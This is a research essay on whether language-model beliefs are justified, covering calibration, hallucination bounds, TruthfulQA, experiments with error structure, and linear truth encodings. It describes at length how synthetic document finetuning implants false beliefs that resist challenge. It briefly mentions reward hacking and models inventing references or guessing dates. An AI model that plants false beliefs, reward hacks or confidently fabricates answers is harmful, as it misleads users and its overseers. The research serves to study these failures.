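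Nobody had trained these models to estimate their own chances of being right, so the result needs explaining. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time on questions where it is 70% confident. It could then lower its loss by taking a little probability away from its top answer on all such questions, and pretraining should make so easy an improvement. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) had proved a general form of this in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* A predictor is well calibrated if no simple adjustment to its outputs would reduce its loss by much, even if it is far from the best possible predictor.

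For a language model, the adjustment is simple only if the model can estimate, before writing the first word, which answer it will reach. That is plausible for the capital of France but much less so for a long calculation. As this predicts, Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models lost their calibration on mathematics when they reasoned step by step. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but well under 100% of the samples gave that answer, so the models were underconfident.

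The explanation also implies that calibration to text is calibration to fact only when the test questions, with their correct answers, resemble the training text. Trivia questions do, because people who write about capitals and film stars mostly agree with the answer key. Nakkiran and colleagues name TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, as a case where they would expect something different. Their result is therefore good evidence about subjects on which writers are usually right, but very weak evidence about the hundred myths.

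Language models are not fully calibrated even to text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares models' uncertainty about the text they generate with their loss on human text, which would match in a calibrated model. Earlier work had found that the gap widens as a passage gets longer, and Cao and colleagues found that larger models accumulate this error about as fast as smaller ones.

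### When a credence is justified

Goldman's theory is about beliefs, which a person either has or lacks. To apply it to a model that assigns probabilities, we need to know what makes a credence, or degree of confidence, justified. In a blog post, *What is justified credence?*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew compares two people who are both 90% confident that tomorrow will be sunny. Aafira is confident because she has noticed that about nine in ten days that follow days like today have been sunny. Halim is confident because he is planning a garden party and badly wants good weather. Only Aafira's credence seems justified.

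Pettigrew takes up Jeff Dunn's proposal that a process for forming credences is reliable if it is well calibrated. To check its calibration, you gather all the credences the process produces, both in actual situations and in similar ones that might easily have arisen, and see whether, for example, the claims it gives 90% credence are true 90% of the time. Halim's method would fail this test because his hopes have no effect on the weather.

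But calibration isn't enough to justify a credence. Suppose an urn holds 100 numbered balls, half white and half black. You draw number 73 and see that it is white. If you look only at the number and assign credence 0.5 to "ball 73 is white", your method is perfectly calibrated, because half the balls are white. The credence is still unjustified, because you ignored the colour in front of you. Following Weng Hong Tang, Pettigrew therefore adds that the credence must also fit the most inclusive grounds the person has.

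He then derives the whole account from accuracy. On his view, a credence is justified if it has the highest expected accuracy, or close to it, given those grounds. If the measure of accuracy is continuous and strictly proper, this is the same as requiring the credence to match the objective probability of the claim given the grounds.

Log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, so pretraining selects a model's probabilities by very nearly the standard that Pettigrew uses for justified credence. This may be the strongest epistemic argument for next-token prediction, but the two standards apply to different claims. When a base model gives the myth a probability of 0.7, that is a good candidate for a justified credence that *this text will state the myth*. It is a justified credence in the myth itself only if 0.7 is the probability that the myth is true given everything the model has to go on.

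If all you know about a question is that 70% of texts give a certain answer, and such answers turn out right about 70% of the time, then 0.7 is a sensible credence. But a model that has also learned which sources are careful, and which answer they give, has better evidence than the proportion alone. If it answers 0.7 anyway, it is disregarding that evidence.

### Errors from error-free text

The problems discussed so far come from what people write. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that even if the training text contained no errors, a well-trained base model should still hallucinate, that is, produce plausible falsehoods, often with confidence.

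The proof isn't trivial, because some models never make errors. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes none, and neither does one that recites its error-free training documents, but both predict new text very badly. A model whose probabilities exactly matched the source of the text would also make no errors, but learning those probabilities would take an impossibly large amount of text.

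Kalai and colleagues divide plausible texts into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Training texts come from a distribution p that gives all its probability to V. The trained model has its own distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the probability that a text sampled from p̂ is in E.

They then use the model to take a test with one repeated question: is this text valid? Half the test items are valid texts drawn from p, and half are errors picked at random, each with equal chance. To get an answer out of the model, they count it as answering "valid" whenever p̂ gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The share of the test it gets wrong is err_iiv ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The bound is

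err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

|V| is the number of valid texts, so |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. Take all the texts to which the model gives more than 1/|E|. Then δ is the difference, ignoring its sign, between the total probability that the model gives this group and the total that p gives it. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the steepness of the cross-entropy loss if you scale the model's probabilities for the whole group up or down together. While δ is above zero, a simple rescaling would lower the loss, so pretraining should make δ small.

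The model can fail the test in two ways, and each leads to errors when it generates text. First, it can accept an error as valid. Each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model must have given an accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, so that error adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. Second, it can reject valid texts. If these have a total probability of 0.3 under p, they make up 0.15 of the test. Since the model is calibrated, it also gives a total probability of about 0.3 to texts below the 1/|E| threshold. Valid texts can receive very little of that, at most 1/|E| each or |V|/|E| in total. Nearly all of the 0.3 therefore goes to errors, which is again about twice 0.15.

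Birthdays illustrate the bound. Suppose the source of the text mentions 1,000 people equally often, but the training sample happens to omit their birthdays. Ignoring leap years, there are 1,000 true statements about when these people were born and 364,000 false ones. A model that has learned how people write about birthdays but has no information about these people can do no better than give each statement a probability of 1/365,000. This is just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the model classifies every statement as false and gets half the test wrong. With err_iiv = 0.5, |V|/|E| = 0.0027 and δ = 0, the bound implies that at least 99.73% of the model's birthday statements will be false. The actual figure is 364 in 365, which is also 99.73%.

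Many birthdays do appear in the training text. To estimate how often a model will face one that doesn't, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's. If you remove one document at random from a collection, the chance that its fact appears nowhere else is exactly the share of documents whose fact occurs only once. That share is therefore a good estimate of how often the next document will contain something new. If 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the pretraining data, you should expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

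The bound is approximate because it leaves out three correction terms. With N training examples, the first is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, which is 0.12 for a million examples and 0.015 for a hundred million. The second is 2/364 for birthdays, and the third is δ. With a hundred million examples and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum is 18%. Kalai and colleagues also give a calibrated learning algorithm whose error rate is no higher than roughly the share of facts seen once, so the bound can't be much improved.

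Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on sets of 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre, and year. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the models' output rose from about 0% to about 50%. The bound allows the share of false statements to be lower than the share of once-seen facts because these models were also miscalibrated, more so when more facts were rare.

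They then used the δ term deliberately. Near the end of fine-tuning a small language model on invented biographies, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times. Calibration got worse, but the hallucination rate dropped by roughly 40% because the model concentrated its output on biographies it had seen often. In two models of the same general design as today's chatbots, the best version of the method reduced the rate by only 8–10%. Both reductions are in the direction the theory predicts, which is awkward for anyone who equates calibration with epistemic virtue.

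*Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier version of the result, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, and separates the claim that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate from the claim about how often. Under the weaker of two sets of assumptions, the error term grows with the size of the corpus until the lower bound on the hallucination rate guarantees nothing. A further assumption about the probabilities of the facts removes that growth. The hope that enough text would end hallucination therefore depends on whether that assumption holds.

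### Reliability by kind of fact

Kalai and colleagues assume that every input is true, so their bound limits what Goldman calls conditional reliability. For the birthday facts in their example, that reliability is at most about 80%. A person with a good memory does better, mainly because they recall nothing when asked for a stranger's birthday. A base model gives a date, because the texts it learned from usually give the date when they mention a birthday.

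The bound implies no errors on facts such as countries' capitals, nearly all of which appear many times in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that a model can learn from examples and apply to new sentences. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the year *The Shining* was published as a contrasting example. No rule determines the year, so a model can learn it only through repetition.

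Repetition in the training text doesn't always prevent errors. In a revised version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) observe that authors publicise their books and articles in many places, so few references should occur just once, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database. So a fact can appear often in the text and the model can still get it wrong because of how it stores the fact.

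This is a problem for the fifth step of the vindicating argument, that training tends to yield true beliefs. On this evidence, that is plausible for beliefs about capitals but false for beliefs about obscure birthdays, even if every document in the training set is accurate. The conclusion that a model's factual beliefs are "in general" justified would then average over cases that have little in common.

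If a model has no information about a person's birthday, giving each date a probability of 1/365 is exactly right and satisfies Pettigrew's conditions. The model goes wrong when it generates text, because it picks one of the dates and states it. The same training can therefore vindicate the model's credences about a stranger's birthday and debunk its assertion that the birthday is 30 September.

That defence of the credences assumes that a model has enough capacity to store them. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study models that must memorise patternless facts with limited capacity. They prove that the best use of that capacity is to give high confidence to some false statements, rather than to forget some facts or decline to answer. On their account, a model can be confidently wrong about arbitrary facts even with perfect data and optimal training.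 If real models are this short of capacity, low confidence will be a less dependable sign of ignorance than the birthday example suggests.

Where the low confidence survives, a user can sometimes detect it by repeating a question. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained chatbot, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though his birthday is in the autumn. The spread of dates shows that the model doesn't have the answer. Kalai and colleagues think models keep guessing after post-training partly because the usual tests give no credit for "I don't know".

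## How true and false claims pass from text into a model

A base model can get a little-known person's birthday wrong even if all its training text is accurate. Real training text also contains many false claims, so the reliability of a model's beliefs depends on how much of the text is true and on how the false claims affect what the model learns.

Conditional reliability, Goldman's test for memory, concerns only what happens to true inputs, so it leaves open what happens to false ones. Suppose that 80% of the claims in a body of text are true, and that pretraining passes on a true claim correctly 98% of the time. If it also passes on every false claim, about 78% of the resulting beliefs will be true. If it instead replaces half of the false claims with the truth, perhaps because other documents contradict them, about 88% will be true. So the accuracy of the model's beliefs depends a good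 deal on whether pretraining only transmits claims or also filters them.

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, regards models as transmitters. Hila borrows the philosopher Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal knowledge, which comes from a reliable process, and reflective knowledge, which includes a grasp of the reasons. Someone who follows the proof that there are transfinite numbers, which measure the sizes of infinite sets, has reflective knowledge of the result. Someone who read it in a good textbook has a reliable belief but can't justify it. Hila puts language models in roughly the textbook reader's position, because they reliably pass on information whose grounds other people established and have no access to those grounds. (Hila also concludes that models can't produce reflective knowledge themselves. That is a stronger claim, and a hard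 one to maintain about a model that finds a new proof and gets it past a proof checker.)

A belief isn't bad just because the person holding it lacks the grounds for it. Commuters cross a bridge relying on engineering standards that most of them couldn't explain, and Hila thinks nobody could get by without this kind of dependence.

Hila accepts the objection that a process that passes on whatever it receives will pass on errors too, and holds that a model's epistemic performance is only as good as its training data. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) make a stronger objection in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They describe text generation as a random walk, in which a model repeatedly picks a next token according to learned probabilities, and argue that nothing in the walk separates true continuations from false ones. On their account, an output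 is accurate when the probabilities happen to match the facts, or when some outside mechanism corrects it.

Text generation includes no step that checks for truth. A kitchen thermometer has no such step either, yet its correct readings aren't luck. Likewise, if training regularly gives true claims more probability than false ones, the match between probabilities and facts isn't luck. Researchers can test whether training does this.

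### Imitative falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, on subjects including health, law and superstitions. Lin and colleagues wanted to distinguish two reasons why a model might state a falsehood. GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, gave 14,812 instead of 152,643 as the product of 1,241 and 123, because it had not learned multiplication well enough from its training text. It also answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis, probably because it had learned that text well. Lin and colleagues call this second kind of error an imitative falsehood, a false answer that is likely given the training text.

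A larger model fits its text more closely, so it should make fewer mistakes in multiplication and state more imitative falsehoods. Lin and colleagues found that the largest models were generally the least truthful, a pattern they called "inverse scaling". In one family of open models, GPT-Neo/J, the largest was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, and the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The best model they tested truthfully answered 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access and about two minutes per question.

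Larger models scored lower on truthfulness partly because the scoring counted "No comment" and true but irrelevant remarks as truthful. Larger models gave more informative answers, so they had more chances to be wrong. The questions might also have been hard for large models for some unrelated reason, because Lin and colleagues had discarded many that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. To check, they wrote questions with the same syntax that didn't involve misconceptions, and the larger models did better on these. This favours the explanation that the models were imitating misconceptions in their training text.

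*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 update from the benchmark's creators, reports that scores now seem to rise with model size even among base models, reversing the earlier inverse scaling. It estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model tested, was probably close to human level, and several generations of models have appeared since. Base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training accounts for much of the improvement.

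The test's scores need careful interpretation because the wording of the answers can reveal which one is true. The original multiple-choice version listed several wrong answers that paraphrased one another, so a test-taker could do well by choosing the odd one out. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% without seeing the question. The test's creators then offered one true and one false answer per question, but Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, found that wording still helped identify the true answer. Their classifier used only six superficial features of an answer, such as its length and number of negations, and distinguished true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy. Negation was the most useful feature, since true answers often deny a myth. When Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs with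 the most revealing wording, leaving 476 of 790, their classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2%, while 14 language models kept roughly the same ranking. The scores therefore seem to measure something besides wording, although the questions have been public since 2021 and newer models may have trained on them.

This reversal could occur even if pretraining had not given models a preference for truth. A better predictor is also better at recognising when an encyclopedia's answer fits the context better than a rumour page's. Lin and colleagues also chose questions whose true answers usually have reliable public evidence, so somebody had already published corrections to most of these myths. A high score therefore shows that a model can repeat known corrections, but it is much weaker evidence about how a model handles misconceptions that most writers share and nobody has yet corrected.

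### Scattered errors and shared errors

TruthfulQA can't show what the training objective does by itself when texts disagree, because nobody controls what people write about mirrors on the web. For *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's chatbots) from scratch on mathematics problems. Each training set contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, and every problem appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one.

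In one version of the training text, each wrong solution contained a randomly chosen mistake. In the other, the mistakes followed a rule, so that all the wrong solutions to differentiation problems, for example, would contain the same kind of mistake. True and false solutions were equally common in both versions and looked alike, so if the models favoured the truth in only one version, the structure of the errors must have been responsible.

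Krestnikov measured the preference by listing every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced for a problem, which came to 12 on average. The correct solution's share of the probability is then

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ)),

where the sum runs over all the wrong solutions on the list. A model that simply matched the frequencies in its text would score 50%, because half of the solutions it saw to each problem were correct.

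| Model size (parameters) | Correct share, scattered errors | Pairwise accuracy, scattered errors | Correct share, one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution got 59.0% of the probability against scattered errors, so training modestly favoured the truth. Against a single consistent false rule, the correct solution never got more than 50% at any model size. The false rule's solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability, so this shortfall doesn't mean that training favoured the false rule. When the solutions were of equal length, the correct one got between 46.7% and 49.3%.

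The low figures for small models trained on text with scattered errors are also misleading, because small models assign some probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in their text. On a related set of problems, Krestnikov trained models on correct solutions only, and the smallest model gave the correct solution only 64.1% of the probability, compared with 99.7% for the largest.

The third column shows the usual measure, pairwise accuracy, which is the proportion of problems on which a model assigns the correct solution a higher probability than one particular wrong one. It makes the preference for truth look far stronger. Suppose a model has no preference and gives half its probability to the correct solution. If it can't predict which of 12 possible mistakes its text contained, it may spread the other half evenly over them, giving each about 4%. The correct solution is then more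 probable than any one mistake, and the model gets a perfect pairwise score simply because its errors are divided. At 86 million parameters, pairwise accuracy is 37.4 points above chance and the correct share is only 9.0 points above it, so the usual measure overstates the effect about fourfold.

Krestnikov confirmed this by training models on text with one false rule per type of problem, and then on text where the false rule was picked at random from two. Pairwise accuracy rose from 47% to 79%, but the correct share went from 47.9% to 47.8%. An earlier version of the paper used that rise as its main evidence that training filters out falsehood, and Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim.

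Spreading errors over many different mistakes still matters in practice, because a user normally sees one answer and not the whole distribution. If 40% of the probability is on the truth and the other 60% is spread evenly over 12 mistakes, each mistake gets 5% and the truth is the most probable answer. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote out their most probable solutions, those trained on scattered errors were right 52.8% of the time, compared with 35.5% for those trained on one false rule per type. So scattered errors can leave the truth as a model's most probable answer even when training has moved no probability towards it. In the 40% example, the right description of the model's confidence in the truth would still be a credence of 0.4.

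The two sorts of error also had different effects when Krestnikov changed how common they were. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that matched frequencies would give the correct one 20%, but the largest model gave it 36.1%. With a consistent false rule, the model favored whichever system was more common. It preferred the false rule on 72% of problems when that rule supplied 60% of the solutions, and on 90% when it supplied 80%.

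In a further experiment, Krestnikov kept the list of possible wrong answers fixed and changed how the text chose among them. In one condition the choice was random, and in another the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem determined the error, so a model that learned the pattern could predict the wrong answer. Across models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct share was about 55–57% when the errors were random and about 43–45% when the model could learn their pattern. In the 474-million-parameter model, however, the correct answer was still nearly twice as probable as the wrong answer that the pattern picked out, so the models may have become less certain about arithmetic without coming to favor the patterned errors.

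Krestnikov originally expected a different explanation, that false systems would lose more to the truth if they took more information to describe, because minimising the loss amounts to compressing the text. But the correct share didn't rise as the false rules stored more constants. It was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% for 1, 4, 16 and 64 constants. The result seems to depend on whether a model can predict the error from the problem. The 55.6% is an exception, because it comes from a single consistent rule that altered only the first multiplication in each problem, and the truth still had some advantage over it. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this.

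Krestnikov used small models and mostly artificial text, and makes no claims about commercial systems. One test used 20,000 real Wikipedia paragraphs and false copies of them made with consistent swaps, so that, for example, "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of both preferred the original in 45.9–48.7% of cases, so they showed no preference for the truth.

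Human errors can be scattered or shared. Mistyped dates and arithmetic slips are scattered, since people working independently rarely make the same one. The myth that we use only ten percent of our brains is shared, because everyone who repeats it gives the same figure. The belief that heavier things fall faster is even closer to Krestnikov's false rules, since it gives a definite wrong prediction for any two objects of different weights. A mistake that hundreds of websites copied from one source is also shared, even if it was random when first made.

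The vindicating argument needs more than its second step, that what people write depends largely on the facts. People's errors must also be independent of one another, or at least less common than the truth. When most writers share a misconception, the training objective gives us no reason to expect a model to correct it.

Sometimes a true answer loses to a false one because its probability is split among several wordings. Asked what happens if you break a mirror, people repeating the superstition can use the memorable phrase "seven years of bad luck", while someone who knows better might write that nothing happens, that the glass breaks, or that you need a broom. If 40% of writers repeated the superstition in the same words and the other 60% used six different phrasings equally often, the superstition would be the most probable single reply, at 40% against 10% for each of the others. Grouping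 answers by meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues did for their trivia questions, would fix this, but a model that writes its most probable sentence doesn't group them.

### Training false facts into a model

A model's belief that people usually bake cakes at 350°F is sensitive if the model would not have held it had it been false. Researchers can't change how people bake to test this, but they can change the training documents while baking habits stay the same.

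Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a chat model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, on documents that treated false claims as true. They used 24 claims. Some were wild, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square. Others were subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The rest were invented news, set either before or after the end of the model's training data. For each claim, an AI model wrote a detailed description of a world in which the claim was true, and then around 40,000 documents from that world, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. Slocum and colleagues mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the chat model on the mixture, using the same kind of next-token loss as in pretraining. This method is called synthetic document finetuning.

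Teaching a model to repeat a sentence is easy, so researchers used three tests to measure how deeply a model believed a claim it had been trained on. They tested generality with tasks that never mentioned the claim. A model trained to believe that 450°F is the standard temperature for cakes had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. They tested robustness by telling the model that someone had trained it on something false, and by having another model argue against the claim over four turns. They tested the model's internal representation of the claim with probes trained on general knowledge to separate true statements from false ones.

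Apart from the wildest claims, the beliefs passed most of these tests. The models applied them in indirectly related tasks and defended them in debate, often citing details from the invented world. The probes usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. Even with up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning, models switched sides 10% of the time or less. By contrast, models that had only read the false claim in their instructions used it in their work but often dropped it when challenged.

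The implanted beliefs usually appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and less plausible claims needed more. Larger models are better at learning whatever their documents contain, and across several model families with 1 to 72 billion parameters, they held the implanted beliefs at least as strongly as smaller models did.

The experiment changed the model's belief without any change in what bakers do, so the facts influence a model's beliefs only through its training documents. A belief from pretraining can still be sensitive to the facts, but only when the documents behind it are. If people baked cakes at 450°F, recipe books would give that figure, and a model trained on them would too. The model's original belief about cakes was therefore probably sensitive, whereas the implanted one depends only on what the researchers decided to write.

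The model learned the most implausible claims less thoroughly. After learning the false law of gravity, it would use the law to solve physics problems, but it could also identify the law as the mistake in a passage that asserted it. What a model has already learned makes it harder for a contradictory claim to take hold, but this favours plausible claims, whether or not they are true. Slocum and colleagues had picked surprising real events from after the end of the model's training data, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and written false versions in which they didn't happen. The model tended to favour the false versions before any of the extra training.

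In a more careful test, the implanted beliefs looked less like ordinary ones. Slocum and colleagues put 20 false and 20 true claims into a smaller model and trained new probes to catch the false ones. The probes caught most of them, but missed all the invented events dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated before. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the claims, because the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise unusually often, and the probes may have picked up traces of that.

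*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that implanted beliefs, like any others, may be role-play or may hold only in some contexts. There is also evidence that such training can fail to change conduct. For *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained the same Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a training task to collect the reward) as compatible with good behaviour. They hoped that a model with this belief could learn to reward hack without misbehaving more widely, but the documents didn't prevent the wider misbehaviour. It may be easier to teach a model an oven temperature than a view of its own conduct, and the experiments on false facts mostly support conclusions about beliefs of the first kind.

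Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to adopt any claim that appeared in a particular slot in its instructions. They used documents about up to 10,000 false claims and placed the relevant claim before each document. They then gave the model claims it had never seen and counted how often it acted on them as if it had always known them, without mentioning the instructions. On simple questions, the original model did this in 9% of cases, compared with 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

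The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, and the model abandoned these beliefs under pressure more easily than beliefs it had learned from a full set of documents. Still, a tool that looked for words like "false" and "wrong" in the model's internal activations found them no more often for these beliefs than for true facts the model recalled. A single sentence from a researcher can determine what this model confidently answers.

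Sutradhar and Roger also found a side effect of implanting a belief in the ordinary way. They asked models about real things, famous fictions such as Hogwarts, and newly made-up things. Models trained on thousands of documents about one false claim lost much of their ability to tell which were real. Many false documents on one subject can therefore damage beliefs about unrelated subjects. Goldman's picture of claims going in and coming out one at a time doesn't capture this effect.

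### The comparison with human testimony

A defender of model beliefs can reply that people also get most of their knowledge of history, medicine or distant countries from others. Hila makes this point about students, who learn most of their abstract knowledge from textbooks and classes and inherit it by trusting a chain of transmission. A student who had never baked, and whose textbooks all gave 450°F, would believe that figure too. If depending on other people's reports were enough to debunk a belief, it would debunk most human beliefs.

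This reply seems right but incomplete. Dependence on reports can't be the flaw in a model's beliefs, and the person who grew up in a closed neo-Nazi community shows that sources can mislead people in the same way. But on this reply, a model's beliefs are only as good as those of a person with the same sources and the same ability to judge them, and models may differ from people in both.

A student's sources have usually been through more selection than a model's training text. Hila argues that the cultural processes that pass on knowledge mostly filter out false theories, so a student rarely meets them. That is plausible for a physics syllabus, but web text contains rumour pages as well as syllabuses, and pretraining rewards a model for predicting both.

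Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model discounts false claims when its training documents give it reason to doubt them. They attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular, and this made no difference to how firmly the model believed them. They then put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make AI models believe something false. The notice reduced belief in the wildest claims but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. A longer notice that identified exactly which parts were false did no better.

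A person who read 40,000 articles with that notice on top would surely discount them. People do sometimes remember a rumour and forget that its source was unreliable, so the difference is partly one of degree, but it is large. The model could recognise the notices, and when Slocum and colleagues asked it directly whether such documents were trustworthy, it easily identified them as false. It could judge the source but apparently didn't do so while learning, and the next-token loss does little to reward doing so.

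Slocum and colleagues did stop the false claims from taking hold by training the model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the claim was true. When they later questioned the model without that instruction, it answered normally. They suspect the training changed only how the model behaves when playing a part. So next-token training doesn't have to turn every sentence into a belief, and a model that learned to treat unreliable documents as someone else playing a part would be much closer to a sensible reader.

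Hila's own answer to the problem of testimony is that a community's chain of trust transmits knowledge only if some members can justify the claims in their own field and everyone monitors how reliable their sources are. On that view, a model can inherit good standing from the people earlier in the chain, much as a commuter does from engineers. It can't keep that standing if they stop checking, and Hila worries that reliable answers from models will tempt people to stop. Later models would then learn from text containing more unchecked claims.

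## How a model can come to separate true statements from false ones

Pretraining doesn't label sentences as true or false, but researchers' probes can often separate true statements from false ones in a model's activations. Researchers call the direction that separates them a truth direction. Truth directions considerably strengthen the vindicating argument if pretraining produces them because it rewards attention to the truth, but less so if they merely reflect something that usually accompanies truth.

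### Why a text predictor might register falsehood

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which holds that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a claim that the Earth is flat is more likely to follow a claim that the moon landing was a hoax than to appear in an encyclopedia. A model that registers the moon landing claim as false can therefore better predict the claim about the Earth.

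False events tended to cluster in a set of 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled every event mentioned. Of the roughly 71,000 mentions labelled as certainly true or certainly false, 2.09% were false. If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time (0.0209 squared). The actual figure was 0.09%. If one mention in an article is false, the chance that another is false therefore rises from about 2% to about 4%.

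This is weak evidence for the hypothesis. Labelling schemes of this kind count an event as certainly false when the text presents it as not having happened, as in "the minister did not resign". An accurate report on a cancelled summit could contain several such events, so the figures show that denials cluster, but not whether falsehoods do. The hypothesis is still very plausible for the web as a whole, where some sites specialise in rumour.

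Ravfogel and colleagues created an artificial text to test what clustering could do without cues from style or subject matter. Each example has four tokens, x, y, x′ and y′, which stand for a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. An English equivalent would be "capital of France, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". Every subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ both attributes in an example are correct, and otherwise the generator picks both at random from a list of |A| attributes. Each example therefore has a hidden true/false bit that governs both halves.

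Suppose a model has memorised the correct attributes and must predict y′. If it ignores the hidden bit and the list is long, the best it can do is give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and spread the remaining 1 − ρ evenly over the list. Its loss is −ln ρ on a true example and −ln(1 − ρ) + ln|A| on a false one, which averages to

−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ) ln|A|.

A model that has worked out the bit from the first pair loses nothing on true examples and ln|A| on false ones, so its average loss is (1 − ρ) ln|A|. The gain from knowing the bit is the difference, which is called the binary entropy of ρ:

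H₂(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ).

At ρ = 0.5 this is 0.69 nats, its highest value. At ρ = 0.99 it is 0.99 × 0.010 + 0.01 × 4.605, or 0.056 nats, about a twelfth as much. At ρ = 1 it is zero, so training on text without errors does not reward a model for distinguishing true statements from false ones.

A model can tell whether an example is true only by comparing the attribute it reads with the one it has memorised, so memorising should come first. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a single-layer transformer on 512 subjects at ρ = 0.99, and it learned in two phases. Within about 1,000 batches it had memorised the attributes, and it predicted the correct one with near certainty even in false examples, where that was a mistake. After about 7,500 batches, or around a million examples, a probe suddenly became able to separate true examples from false ones. At about the same time, the model became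 less confident in the memorised attribute when the first half of an example was false. The second phase came later at higher values of ρ, and it still occurred at 0.999 but not at exactly 1.

They also worked out how the simplest version of the model does this. It adds a vector for the subject to a vector for the attribute, and training shapes these vectors so that a correct pair largely cancels out while a mismatched pair leaves a large remainder. The network then rescales every result to a standard length. When the remainder is small, rescaling enlarges everything else, including the signal for the second answer, so the prediction becomes more confident. When the remainder is large, the prediction becomes flatter. Rescaling also puts true and false examples on opposite sides of a boundary that a simple probe can find.

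Some of this carries over to real models. Llama3-8B, an open model released in 2024, gave the correct ending of a sentence about 4.5 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. Shifting its activations in the direction from the average for false statements to the average for true ones tended to raise the probability of the correct ending, even after false sentences.

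The two phases were less distinct in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies saved during pretraining. Between step 1,000 and step 143,000, the share of facts the model completed correctly rose from 0.6% to 87.5%. The AUC of a probe for whether the preceding sentences were true rose from 0.47 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe was already improving before memorisation levelled off, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that rescaling created the separation. They present their mechanism as one of several possible routes.

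### The usual answer and the true one

Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that "truth" in the artificial text is just the attribute that appears most often with a subject. They made the errors random, so the most frequent answer was always the correct one. On this account, a model separates true statements from false ones by whether they agree with what texts usually say.

Real text can separate the two, as when rumour pages and encyclopedia pages disagree about a myth. Telling such pages apart lowers the loss whichever side is right, so training doesn't favour marking the encyclopedias as the true ones. If most pages are rumour pages and the model marks statements by comparing them with the usual answer, as the small transformer does, it will mark the myths as true.

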